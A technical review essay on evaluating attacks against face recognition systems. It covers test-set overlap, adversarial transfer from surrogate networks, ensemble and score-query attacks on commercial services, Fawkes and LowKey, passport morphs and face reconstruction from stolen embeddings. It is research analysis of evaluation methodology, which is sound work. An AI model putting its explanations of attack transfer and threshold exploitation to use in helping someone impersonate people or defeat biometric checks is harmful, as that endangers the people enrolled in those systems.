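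Attempts to remove overlap don't always work. WebFace42M's creators say they removed people who appear in IJB-C and LFW. LFW seems to have almost no overlap with WebFace42M, but Dai and colleagues' software flagged 14.3% of IJB-C's people as still present. A check by eye suggests that about 10% really are, or between 7% and 11% depending on how one counts the pictures too poor to judge.

### Does RFW overlap the training data?

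Many face recognition models were almost certainly trained on people who appear in the RFW test set. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that Wang and colleagues drew RFW from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity pictures that Microsoft later discontinued over privacy violations. MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are cleaned versions of the same collection. Linghu and colleagues therefore rule out using RFW to test any network trained on MS-Celeb-1M, unless its developers first removed RFW's people from the training data, as some have done.

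Other researchers have tested such networks on RFW anyway. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.40% for a network trained on MS1MV2. Friedlander and colleagues tested master faces on six models, three of which (MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace) were also trained on MS1MV2. They set thresholds on RFW so that false matches and false non-matches were equally common. Both rates were about 0.3 to 0.4% for those three models and about 4% for the other three. The models trained on MS1MV2 are also newer and would probably have done better even on unfamiliar faces, so the test can't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to familiarity.

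RFW's creators removed people who also appeared in CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2, two smaller training collections, after checking the closest matches by hand, but they may have missed some. *TEMPER* (2026) excluded 552 of RFW's people, nearly 5%, because they shared a name with someone in VGGFace2's training data. Different people can share a name, so the true overlap could be smaller.

An attack's success rate can rise or fall when the same people appear in the model's training data and the test data. People the model was trained on are harder to impersonate because it separates them more clearly from others. But a threshold set on their faces is also lower, and therefore easier for an attack to reach. Without a test on people the model wasn't trained on, readers can't tell which effect is larger.

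### When the attacker knows the population

Terhörst and colleagues criticise earlier master-face studies for testing on faces from the same source as those used to build the attack. But an attacker may well have such faces. Someone targeting a company can collect staff portraits from its website, and someone targeting a national identity system can gather pictures of that country's residents. For these attackers, building and testing on the same population is more realistic, and a cross-dataset test would understate the risk.

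This argument holds only if the attacker could obtain a similar sample of faces, including similar photographs. The people in the test must also be held out, because an attacker who already has a victim's picture could attack that person directly. Finally, the test population has to resemble the people enrolled in a real system. In one experiment, Friedlander and colleagues split LFW into 4,038 people for building the attack and 1,711 for testing it. This simulates an attacker who knows that the targets are people from old news stories, a group that few real systems enrol. Their RFW sample is more diverse and follows the world's ethnic mix, but a bank or employer doesn't enrol people in those proportions.

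Knowing the target population may also give an attacker little help against an unfamiliar recognition model. The master faces that Terhörst and colleagues tested were built largely from LFW, yet they matched almost nobody in LFW on newer models. To measure how much this knowledge helps, researchers could build one attack from the target population and another from a different collection, test both on the same held-out people with the same model and threshold, and compare their success rates.

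## Testing an attack on recognition models it was not built for

An attacker who wants to fool a bank or a border gate rarely has a copy of its recognition model, and usually has to build the attack on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can access. In published tests, the same altered photographs often fool the surrogate every time but fool another network less than one time in five. How to interpret such a result depends on why the attack failed on the other network and which networks the researchers chose as targets.

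### Why an attack fits its surrogate

A typical attack adjusts the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to raise the surrogate's score. Some of the changes exploit features that most recognition models respond to, while others exploit quirks of the surrogate's training. Both kinds raise the surrogate's score, so the attack can't use that score to distinguish them.

A simplified model shows how much weaker an attack can be on the target than on the surrogate. A network's gradient is the direction of pixel change that raises its score fastest. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the two gradients are equally long, a small change along the surrogate's gradient that raises the surrogate's score by R raises the target's by about ρR. Suppose a photograph starts with a score of 0.05 against the victim on both networks, both thresholds are 0.30,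 and the attack adds 0.80 on the surrogate. The surrogate's score rises to 0.85, above the threshold. If ρ is 0.2, the target's score rises only to 0.21, and the attack fails.

Attacking several surrogates at once helps because their peculiarities partly cancel. Suppose each gradient combines a direction common to all networks with a private one, so that any two networks have a cosine of 0.2. An alteration of the same size built on n surrogates then has a cosine with an unseen target's gradient of

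0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/n)

This is 0.2 for one surrogate and 0.35 for six. With six surrogates, the target's score in the example reaches 0.33 and the attack succeeds, although the attacker has learned nothing about the target.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) mapped which parts of a picture most influenced each recognition model's decision in *RobFR*, an early benchmark of attacks on face recognition. These parts varied from one model to another, even on the same photograph.

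Two papers that tested the same four recognition models allow a rough check of whether attacks overfit their surrogates, the models they are built on. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, ran a plain attack called FIM for up to 1,500 steps. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters*, ran it for up to 200 steps on the same LFW pairs, with the same limit on pixel changes. The shorter attack transferred better in all twelve combinations of surrogate and target, by 0.2 to 8 percentage points. This would be expected if the later steps mostly fit the surrogate, although other settings may also have differed.

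### Test protocols

Researchers use four main set-ups, which answer different questions:

| Protocol | What the attacker has | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target network | Whether pictures that fool this network exist and can be found from the inside |
| One surrogate, one target | One other network | How well this attack carries over between these two networks |
| Leave-one-out | Every network in a pool except the target | How well an attacker with several surrogates does against the remaining one |
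| Commercial system | Surrogates, and sometimes the service's answers | Success against one service, as it was on the day of the test |

Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Sibling-Attack*, used three networks as surrogates, then tested their attack on two other networks in the laboratory and finally on the commercial services Face++ and Microsoft. On two collections of faces, the attack succeeded against Face++ in 86.5% and 96.1% of cases, compared with 58.1% and 64.3% for the best earlier attack.

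Attack success rates are harder to compare between commercial services than between laboratory models, because the services may differ in how strictly they match faces. For Face++, Li and colleagues used the threshold that the company documents as allowing one false match in 1,000. Microsoft published no such threshold, so Li and colleagues counted the service's own decisions.

### Four networks that are not four independent systems

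Many papers use the same four target models, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested every combination of these models on 1,000 pairs from LFW, with thresholds set for an FMR of 0.1%. The table gives impersonation success for DI, an attack that randomly transforms the picture at each step to reduce overfitting.

| Surrogate | FaceNet | MobileFace | IRSE50 | IR152 |
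|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 17.2% |
| MobileFace | 32.5% | 100% | 97.3% | 17.7% |
| IRSE50 | 45.6% | 97.7% | 100% | 57.5% |
| IR152 | 24.0% | 15.2% | 49.7% | 100% |

MobileFace and IRSE50 behave almost like one network. An attack built for either one works on the other more than 97% of the time, so testing on both adds little information.

The reason for their similarity is less clear. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace have the same input size and use residual blocks, which add each block's input to its output. FaceNet has a larger input size and an Inception design, which runs filters of several sizes side by side. But a shared block type and input size can't fully explain the similarity, because attacks built on MobileFace work less often on IR152 than on FaceNet. For the same reason, sampling the altered pixels at the same positions, which can create false transfer,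 is unlikely to explain most of it. The networks may share training photographs or a training procedure, but neither paper names the training collections in its description of the four models.

The twelve transfer results average 42%, or 31% without the two between MobileFace and IRSE50. Either average estimates how often this attack would succeed for a surrogate and target picked at random from this pool. Success rates against the systems that banks and governments use could be different, because researchers chose these four networks for their availability.

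Even if the pool were a random sample of real systems, it would be far too small. Attacks built on MobileFace succeed on the other three networks 32.5%, 97.3% and 17.7% of the time, an average of 49%. Treating the three as independent draws gives a 95% margin of error of ±105 percentage points, which covers every possible rate from 0% to 100%. The margin from testing 1,000 pairs of faces is at most about 3 points. Papers that report only the margin from the number of face pairs make their estimate of the transfer rate look more precise than it is.

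Leave-one-out tests make the problem worse. When MobileFace is the target, IRSE50 is among the surrogates, and vice versa. Two of the four tests are therefore close to white-box tests, and they raise the average.

An average over surrogates can also hide the main risk. Attacks on IR152 succeed 31% of the time on average, but 57.5% of the time when they are built on IRSE50. An attacker who can try pictures built on several surrogates doesn't need to know in advance which one works best.

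### Early comparisons of model types

Yang and colleagues built a more varied pool of fifteen networks and used each in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the others. The pool included one architecture trained with five different losses (the formulas that a network minimises during training) and seven architectures trained with the same loss. Attacks transferred well between networks from the same architectural family, and between several networks trained with similar margin-based losses. Attacks built on FaceNet transferred worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to FaceNet's unusual architecture and loss, but they used a ready-made version instead of training it themselves, so its training data could also be responsible.

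The benchmark also concludes that architecture matters more than loss for resisting attacks. Its white-box results support this for dodging but not for impersonation. The researchers measured the smallest pixel change, on a scale of 0 to 255, that let an iterative attack succeed on half the pictures:

| What varied | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven architectures, one loss | 1.17–1.78 | 0.77–1.09 |
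| Five losses, one architecture | 1.41–1.78 | 0.92–1.41 |

The lowest and highest dodging figures in the second row belong to networks trained with AM-Softmax and CosFace, two losses that the paper lists with the same formula. The difference must come from something else in the training, such as the margin or the random starting values. The paper has only one network for each loss, so its results can't separate these influences.

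*Ulixes* (Cilloni, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found very little transfer between model types. The paper introduced a dodging tool and measured how much its alterations reduced accuracy on the LFW verification pairs. Alterations built on FaceNet reduced FaceNet's accuracy by 76%, VGGFace's by 6% and DeepFace's by 1%. Those built on DeepFace reduced DeepFace's accuracy by 32% and the others' by 2 to 4%.

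The paper also reports full transfer between two FaceNet networks trained on different collections, but this is weak evidence that training data hardly matters. The two networks have identical results, to the percentage point, for all ten kinds of alteration, as do two VGGFace networks with different architectures. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to agree so exactly. The 76% drop is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that FaceNet's accuracy on altered LFW pictures fell from 99.01% to 61.75%. The contrast between model types is large enough that it would remain even if the figures contained some error.

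### Architecture and loss with the same training data

In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) controlled the comparison better by training all their laboratory networks on the same collection, VGGFace2. They varied the architecture (ResNet or Inception), the loss (SphereFace or DeepID) and the random starting values. Their attack is a neural network that alters a photograph in one pass, changing each pixel by up to about 8 on the 255-point scale. They tested it on people whose pictures they had not used to train it.

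The table shows how often a recognition model still picked the right person from a gallery of 100 after an attack built on a single ResNet trained with SphereFace. Lower figures mean a more successful attack, and random guessing would give 1%.

| Target | Changed from the surrogate | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | Nothing | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| Six ResNets, SphereFace | Random start | 82.0% | 18.0% |
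| Six ResNets, DeepID | Random start and loss | 77.4% | 19.4% |
| Four Inception networks, SphereFace | Random start and architecture | 78.9% | 44.0% |

A new random start alone raises accuracy from zero to 18.0%, or to 21.6% if the surrogate is one of the six. Changing the loss as well makes almost no further difference, while changing the architecture restores another 26 percentage points. Without the row for random starts, a reader comparing the first and third rows might conclude that a different loss protects against the attack.

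The effect of architecture depends on which architecture the surrogate uses. With an Inception surrogate, accuracy falls to 16.4% for Inception targets and 26.7% for ResNet targets, a gap of only about 10 points. Two architectures and two losses are also too few to show that architecture generally matters more than loss.

### From success on the surrogate to "face recognition is vulnerable"

Papers and news reports often move from a white-box result to a claim about face recognition as a whole. Written out, the argument needs three steps:

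1. The attack makes the surrogate accept altered photographs much more often than chance.
2. Deployed systems share the weakness that the attack exploits, or attackers can get hold of their networks.
3. Therefore, attackers can fool deployed systems.

A white-box test can establish the first premise but gives no evidence for the second. In the four-network grid above, the attack built on IR152 succeeds 100% of the time on IR152 and 15.2% of the time on MobileFace. A paper that reported only the result on IR152 would overstate the danger to a system using MobileFace, unless the attacker also had MobileFace.

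In white-box tests in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, pixel changes of less than two levels out of 255 were enough to fool each of the fifteen ordinarily trained networks on half the pictures. It would be surprising if another network of this kind had no such weakness, but an outsider may not be able to find the changes that fool it. White-box tests assume that the attacker has access to the network itself. This is most plausible when a company builds its product on a public network, or stores its own network on customers' phones, where a skilled attacker might extract it.

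### From failed transfer to "other systems are safe"

The opposite argument has more gaps:

1. An attack built on one network rarely succeeds on another.
2. No realistic attacker could do much better with other surrogates, methods or access.
3. Other systems are about as hard to attack as the one tested.
4. Therefore, other systems are safe.

A transfer test supports only the first premise. The second is often false for the networks in the test. IR152 resists more than 80% of the DI attacks built on MobileFace but none of those built on IR152 itself, so its resistance comes from the attacker's lack of information about it.

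Better methods can shrink that advantage even when the attacker starts with the same surrogate. The attack in the 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues trains further versions of the surrogate, some from the existing network and some from scratch, and targets many of them together. These are the results with MobileFace as the starting point, again on LFW at an FMR of 0.1%:

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
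|---|---|---|---|
| FIM, the plain attack | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| DI, the best older attack | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| Many versions of the surrogate | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| The full new method | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Attacks built on MobileFace fooled FaceNet 7.5% of the time with FIM and 90.8% of the time with another method. A researcher who had tested only FIM might have concluded that FaceNet was safe from attacks built on MobileFace.

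The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which uses an extra collection of training photographs that most of the older attacks don't. If the target models were trained on photographs of some of the same people, part of the improvement could come from that overlap. But a real attacker can also download a training collection, so the older figures would still be a poor guide to the risk. The gain is smaller when the attack is built using FaceNet, with success on IR152 rising from 7.8% with FIM to 42.6% with the new method.

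Hussain and colleagues saw a similar reversal. A single Inception network, which has a different architecture from a ResNet, still identified 43.5% of people after an attack built on one ResNet, but only 5.3% after an attack built on six. The six ResNets differed only in their random initialization, which fits the idea that the quirks of individual networks cancel out when an attack has to work on several.

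An attacker may also be able to use the target system's responses. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that creates a new face that differs from the victim's in a chosen attribute, such as sex, but that the system still accepts as the victim. The researchers tested it on Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold, first by transfer alone and then with similarity scores from the service.

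| Victims from | Generated face | Transfer only | With 100 scores per victim | With calibration as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 47.96% | 71.75% | 91.45% |
| LFW | Female | 23.80% | 60.19% | 86.46% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 69.33% | 93.87% |
| FairFace | Female | 0% | 57.93% | 91.00% |

On FairFace, a transfer test would have suggested that the service was almost completely safe. However, according to the paper, transfer attacks on this collection "were not performed at all except for one case", so there is some doubt about what the two near-zero figures mean. The LFW results show the same pattern and don't raise this doubt.

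The calibration is a one-time step that compares the attack's 100 standard images with one another, which takes 4,950 comparisons. The paper's description of the attack as needing a single batch of 100 images leaves out this step. The attack also needs numerical scores, so it would not work as described on a system that returned only "accept" or "reject". At the threshold of 0.99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the best success rate in these tests was 13.70%. The service's safety therefore depends on its threshold and on whether it returns scores, and a transfer test alone would not measure the effect of either.

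The third premise also fails, because commercial systems differ a great deal. Hussain and colleagues sent photographs altered by the same attack to Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon's service still matched 30.2% of pairs showing the same person, down from 91.0%, while Microsoft's matched 2.1%, down from 83.0%. Microsoft's overall accuracy, which fell to 50.1%, understates the attack's effect because half the pairs showed different people and the service could get those right by rejecting nearly everything.

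Croft and colleagues found that a different face detector can be enough to weaken an attack, so a failure to transfer might not involve the recognition model.

A failed transfer shows that this attack, built with these surrogates, does not work well on this system. That is useful to an operator because many attackers will use published tools without improving them. Repeated failures with many methods and very different surrogates would be stronger evidence. But to find out how well the system resists an attack designed for it, testers need to design one, with access to the network or at least to its scores. A vendor can give them that access without publishing the model.

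### Changing one factor at a time

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training data. Researchers could do so by dividing a large collection into two groups of people, A and B, and training several networks on each with the same architecture, loss and image preparation. They would then build an attack on one A network and test it on another A network and on a B network. If the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the second A network and 50% on the B network, the 30-point difference would be due to training on different people, because both figures include the loss from a new random start. Repeating the test with B drawn from another collection would show how much further a different style of photograph lowers the success rate.

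The same method works for architecture and loss, provided that every comparison includes networks that differ only in their random start. Changing one factor at a time from one baseline could still miss interactions between factors. For example, a difference in training data might greatly reduce transfer between two ResNets but barely affect it between a ResNet and an Inception network, where most of the transfer is already lost. Testing two architectures, two losses and two training sets in every combination, with three random starts each, would take 24 networks and give 552 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. Each network would appear in 46 of those pairs, so the pairs would not be independent. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling networks, just as a test of impostor pairs should resample people.

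The results would help researchers choose better pools. If architecture mattered most, a pool would need several unrelated designs. If training data mattered most, four different architectures trained on photographs of the same celebrities could still behave much like one system. A company that trained on its own private photographs would then be harder to attack by transfer than tests on public networks suggest.

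## Old and new recognition models: when vulnerability is overstated or understated

Many networks in published attack tests date from 2015 to 2018, so a vendor can dismiss a bad result by saying the model is outdated. Whether that is fair depends on the attack and on what "outdated" means. Newer models block some old attacks almost completely, but they accept certain other manipulated photographs about as often as older models did.

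### What "outdated" can mean

A model is old if its design, training method and training data have been public for years. It is weak if it rejects many more genuine comparisons than current models do at the same false match rate (FMR). It is out of use if no operator still runs it.

Models of the same age can differ greatly in accuracy. Grother, Ngan and Watson illustrate this in *NIST Symposium* with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014, NEC's and Cogent's, failed to match them. To accept the pair, NEC's would have needed a threshold that also accepts 0.2% of strangers, and Cogent's would have needed one that accepts 48%. Algorithms from 2021 and 2022 matched the pair at a threshold that accepts fewer than one stranger in two million. This example is only an illustration because it uses a single pair.

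A recent model can also be fairly weak and have no known users. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) adapted CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, to recognise faces. The adapted model identified 92% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 96.6% for MagFace, which came out two months after CLIP. The researchers knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP. Yet the adapted model withstood LowKey, a tool for altering photographs that fools MagFace.

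Old and weak algorithms may still be in use. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk.

### How a weak model exaggerates impersonation

A weak model separates people poorly, so impostors' scores overlap more with those of genuine users. Its operator has to admit more impostors or reject more genuine users. Suppose that genuine and impostor scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are five standard deviations apart on an older model and seven on a newer one. Suppose also that an attack raises an impostor's score by two standard deviations on either model.

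| Threshold | Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 2% of genuine users | FMR | 0.16% | 0.00004% |
| | Attack success | 17% | 0.16% |
| Gives an FMR of 0.16% | Genuine users rejected | 2% | 0.003% |
| | Attack success | 17% | 17% |

The attack works about a hundred times as often on the older model if both operators turn away the same share of customers, but equally often on both models if the operators choose the same FMR. In this example, testing on the older model therefore overstates the danger only for operators who have used a newer model's accuracy to set a stricter threshold.

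Most attack papers compare models at the same FMR, which removes this advantage of the newer model. Any remaining difference depends on how far the attack moves each model's scores, and a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't determine that.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs before people post them online. If a company collects these pictures for a face search engine, it stores embeddings that don't match those of the person's unaltered pictures. The search engine should then fail to recognise an ordinary picture of the person, for example from a security camera. Researchers call this data poisoning. The user alters the reference pictures, whereas in ordinary dodging the user alters the picture that the system is trying to recognise.

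To alter a photograph x, Fawkes picks a photograph y of a very different person and searches for a small change δ that minimises

Dist(Φ(y), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ

Here Φ gives the surrogate network's embedding of a picture, and ρ limits how visible the change may be. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 95% protection, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The paper dismissed adversarial glasses and hats partly because any tracker that updates its model can defeat them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made the same objection to the Fawkes tool, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021.

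The researchers simulated a search engine with pictures of 530 celebrities from the FaceScrub dataset. They altered all of one celebrity's stored pictures at the tool's strongest setting and left the other 529 celebrities' pictures unaltered. They then searched with unaltered pictures of that one celebrity and counted the tool as successful when the closest stored picture showed someone else. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities and averaged the results.

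On a network called WebFace, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The table shows which tools gave substantial protection on which models.

| Recognition model | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | LowKey (January 2021) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes (surrogate) | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes (surrogate) |
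| MagFace (March 2021) | No | Yes | No |
| Adapted CLIP | No | No | No |
| WebFace retrained against the tools | No | No | No |

Fawkes 1.0 caused errors on 100% of searches with Celeb1M, its surrogate model, but failed on MagFace. Both networks are ResNets trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so sharing training data and a broadly similar architecture was not enough for the attack to transfer.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present the results as evidence that protection fades over time, but the dates only partly support this. The table is better evidence that the tools fail on unfamiliar models, whatever their age. Fawkes 0.3 already failed on older models such as FaceNet, and Fawkes 1.0 appeared a month after MagFace. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, although the researchers adapted CLIP with software from July 2021.

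A separate experiment tested the effect of time more directly, using networks that name objects in photographs. The researchers built an attack on four networks from 2015 and tried it on later ones. The attack reduced the accuracy of a December 2015 network from 76% to 8%, a May 2018 network from 85% to 49%, and an October 2020 network from 83% to 57%. Later networks clearly tended to resist the attack better, but the trend was irregular. Two networks from May 2019 with the same architecture but different training had accuracies of 26% and 44% under attack. The paper overstates the trend when it calls the attack "near-ineffective" on later models, since the 2020 network still lost 26 percentage points.

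Higher accuracy doesn't explain CLIP's resistance either. Before it was adapted to faces, CLIP's error rate was 17% on ordinary searches and 29% under LowKey. Full training on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. The version in the table is a weighted average of the original and fully trained networks, with error rates of 8% on ordinary searches and 16% under LowKey.

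A search company can run the public tools itself instead of waiting for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures of 265 other people and trained WebFace to recognise each person in both altered and unaltered pictures. People who used the tools were then no harder to identify than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it detected 99.8% of altered pictures of 20 others. But a detector trained only on pictures altered with LowKey detected 43.9% of those altered with Fawkes.

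A search engine can resist attacks without becoming less accurate. In one set-up, the company used MagFace for most searches and a more resistant model only when MagFace had low confidence in its result. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed the second model, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

The experiment favoured the tools in two ways. The pictures were already aligned, so the alterations did not have to work after unfamiliar image preparation. The researchers also counted only the closest match, while a police officer might look through 50 candidates. But a real database would contain far more than 530 people, so a lookalike would more often be the closest match. Results on a second collection, with 150 celebrities, followed the same pattern.

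### A published photograph cannot adapt

Someone who posts a photograph altered to prevent face recognition can't change the copies that other people have already saved. A search company can keep its copies and run every later model on all of them. Suppose the alteration works 90% of the time against today's best model, 70% against next year's and 10% against one released in five years. A person who expects searches in five years should count on 10%.

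A better tool doesn't restore the protection of old pictures. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered half of a person's pictures with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0, Celeb1M misidentified the person only 6% of the time. A single unaltered picture online also greatly reduced the protection. Many people posted such pictures before these tools existed, and a company can search them.

The tools might still hide someone from a stalker with old software. A tool that made secret random changes for each user might also be harder to train against, but the researchers call designing one an open problem, and it could still fail on a new type of model.

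At a login screen, the order is reversed. The bank installs its recognition model first, and the attacker can then design a photograph to fool it. A new model that rejects photographs designed for an old one may still be fooled by photographs designed for it. Such a test result can therefore be weak evidence that a bank is safe, even when it is strong evidence against a privacy tool.

Later privacy tools have the same timing problem because they also alter each photograph before the user posts it. Their published results, often above 90% protection against unfamiliar models, can also be too high because of how the test images were prepared, which is separate from the age of the recognition model. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that realistic image preparation removed much of a standard attack's protection and reduced another's by 7%.

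### Morphed photographs

A morph is a face image blended from photographs of two people. An accomplice can use a morph to apply for a passport, and the other person can then travel on that passport. Grother and colleagues cite more than 1,000 reported cases across the European Union.

Like a picture altered with Fawkes, a morph in a passport stays the same for years while border agencies update their software. Morphs don't seem to be gradually losing their effect, as they should if newer models generally resisted old attacks. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan presented results for five leading developers in 2026. Over seven years, their algorithms had become much better at recognising genuine users but little if at all better at resisting morphs.

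NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation last updated in January 2026, counts a morph as successful only if both people match it. It sets each algorithm's threshold at an FMR of 0.01% and compares morph success with the share of genuine comparisons that the algorithm rejects. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, gave these examples:

| Algorithm | Morphs that match both people | Genuine comparisons rejected |
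|---|---|---|
| An ordinary algorithm | 39% | 1.2% |
| Cybercore | 24% | Under 1% |
| Tinkoff | 11% | 2.4% |
| An algorithm designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The morph-resistant algorithm would turn away about 1,120 of 10,000 honest travellers, compared with 120 for the ordinary one. Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* reported in 2020 that more accurate algorithms are generally more likely to accept morphs. But Cybercore's algorithm did better than the ordinary one on both measures, so higher accuracy doesn't have to mean greater vulnerability.

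Some of the pattern is unavoidable, because an algorithm that rejects many pictures of the right person will also reject many morphs. But this explains only a small part of the difference. If the ordinary algorithm were changed to reject 11.2% of each person's comparisons at random, its morph success rate would fall from 39% to about 31%, not to 4.8%.

Academic tests across model generations give a less consistent picture. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) concludes that more accurate systems are more vulnerable, mainly from a comparison of FaceNet with the weaker VGG-Face. Its comparison of FaceNet with the newer ArcFace, at an FMR of 0.1%, is mixed:

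| Type of morph | Role of the morph | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (blends matching facial landmarks) | Stored picture | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| OpenCV | New picture | 72.0% | 73.8% |
| StyleGAN2 (generates a new face) | Stored picture | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | New picture | 11.0% | 18.3% |

ArcFace is more vulnerable to the StyleGAN2 morphs but much less vulnerable to the OpenCV morphs when the morphs are the stored pictures. *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022) also finds that models that recognize faces better are more vulnerable, but it tests the same three kinds of model, so it adds little evidence about newer generations.

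*MorCode* (2024) compares three margin-based models at an FMR of 1%. Its combined vulnerability score is 92.25% for ArcFace, 96.27% for MagFace and 93.22% for AdaFace, the newest of the three. All three scores are lower at an FMR of 0.1%, but MagFace is still the most vulnerable.

### Why better recognition can admit more morphs

*TetraLoss* (2024) calls the link between accuracy and vulnerability the "morphing attack paradox". The usual explanation is that an accurate model tolerates changes in a person's appearance, such as ageing or a new hairstyle, and can treat a morph as another such change.

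A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that two photographs of the same person have an average similarity of g, and that unrelated people's embeddings are at right angles. A morph halfway between two people is then 45 degrees from each, so its average similarity to a new photograph of either is about g × cos 45°, or 0.71g. With an older model where g = 0.40, the morph scores 0.28 and fails at a threshold of 0.30. With a newer model where g = 0.60, it scores 0.42 and passes.

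With the newer model, an operator could also set a threshold of 0.50, which would reject the average morph and still accept the average genuine pair, although it would turn away more people whose appearance had changed. Operators normally set thresholds from the scores of pairs of strangers, which don't show how morphs score. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) describes morph scores as falling between those of strangers and those of genuine pairs.

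Strict thresholds work against morphs, but they also reject more genuine users. In one test in *Face Morphing* (2022), only 1.3% of morphs succeeded at a false match rate of 0.1%, but the system rejected so many genuine users that the paper describes it as impractical.

A model can in principle tolerate changes in age and hairstyle without confusing similar people. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) argues that a model good enough at distinguishing similar identities would treat a morph as a different person from those blended into it. Tests on twins by Wu and colleagues showed that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. *TetraLoss* proposes training it directly by pushing the embeddings of morphs away from those of the people in them.

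NIST hopes that solving the twins problem will also solve the morphing problem, according to Biometric Update. Algorithm updates have not yet solved the twins problem. Grother and colleagues show algorithms from Idemia and Paravision falsely matching a pair of twins and a pair of sisters, and a later NIST presentation shows newer versions from both companies making the same kind of mistake.

The tolerance explanation therefore fits the general pattern, but the exceptions suggest that the trade-off comes from how developers train models and how operators set thresholds, rather than from accuracy itself.

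### Faces rebuilt from stored embeddings

An attacker who steals a database of embeddings can try to generate face images that produce similar embeddings. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) distinguishes two tests of such an image. The first compares it with the photograph used to calculate the stolen embedding, and the second compares it with a different photograph of the same person. The second test is usually more relevant to an attack on another system, which probably holds a different photograph of the victim.

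Reconstructing faces from embeddings has become more practical. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) uses a large ready-made face generator and an adapter that translates each recognition model's embeddings into a form the generator can use, so the attacker doesn't have to train a new generator for every target. *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attack that needs no training and warns that operators often store embeddings unencrypted because they consider them harmless.

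It is much less clear whether newer recognition models make the attack easier. Their embeddings may describe identity more precisely, which would help an attacker. Because they tolerate changes in appearance, an imperfect reconstruction could also be more likely to match another photograph of the same person. But if a newer model separates similar people better, it could reject the reconstructed face because of a small error.

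Comparing success rates from 2017 and 2025 can't show how a recognition model's age affects its vulnerability, because image generators improved along with recognition models. A fair test would apply the same reconstruction method to old and new models trained on the same people. It would then compare the results at the same false match rate (FMR), using different photographs of the victims.

Updating the recognition model gives only partial protection after embeddings are stolen. The old embeddings no longer work directly in the new system, but an attacker can rebuild a face image from them and show it to any model. Like published photographs, the stolen data stays the same while the methods for exploiting it improve, which in this case helps the attacker.

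### Which model to test

Testing only the newest recognition model can understate the vulnerability of systems that run an older one. Grother and colleagues found that, at an FMR of one in a million, algorithms from Rank One Computing, a US company, rejected 28% of genuine comparisons in 2017 and less than 0.2% in 2023. They also found that the company's miss rate for searches among 1.6 million people fell from 31% in 2018 to less than 0.3% in 2023. An operator with the 2017 algorithm would probably choose a looser threshold to avoid rejecting so many users, and that would make impersonation easier than a test on the 2023 version suggests.

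Grother and colleagues urge operators to update regularly and to write contracts that allow it. This suggests that some operators fall behind, but the slides don't give the number of old systems or how often they are updated. Evidence about systems in use is scarce, although parts of the US government have tested the algorithms they use and found them vulnerable to morphs.

Updating a recognition model can also take a lot of work. Embeddings from different networks are not comparable, so the operator has to calculate new ones for everyone enrolled. According to Kim and colleagues, only some systems keep the face image as well as the embedding. Without the images, an operator would have to photograph everyone again, which is easy for the owner of one phone but very hard for a national identity system.

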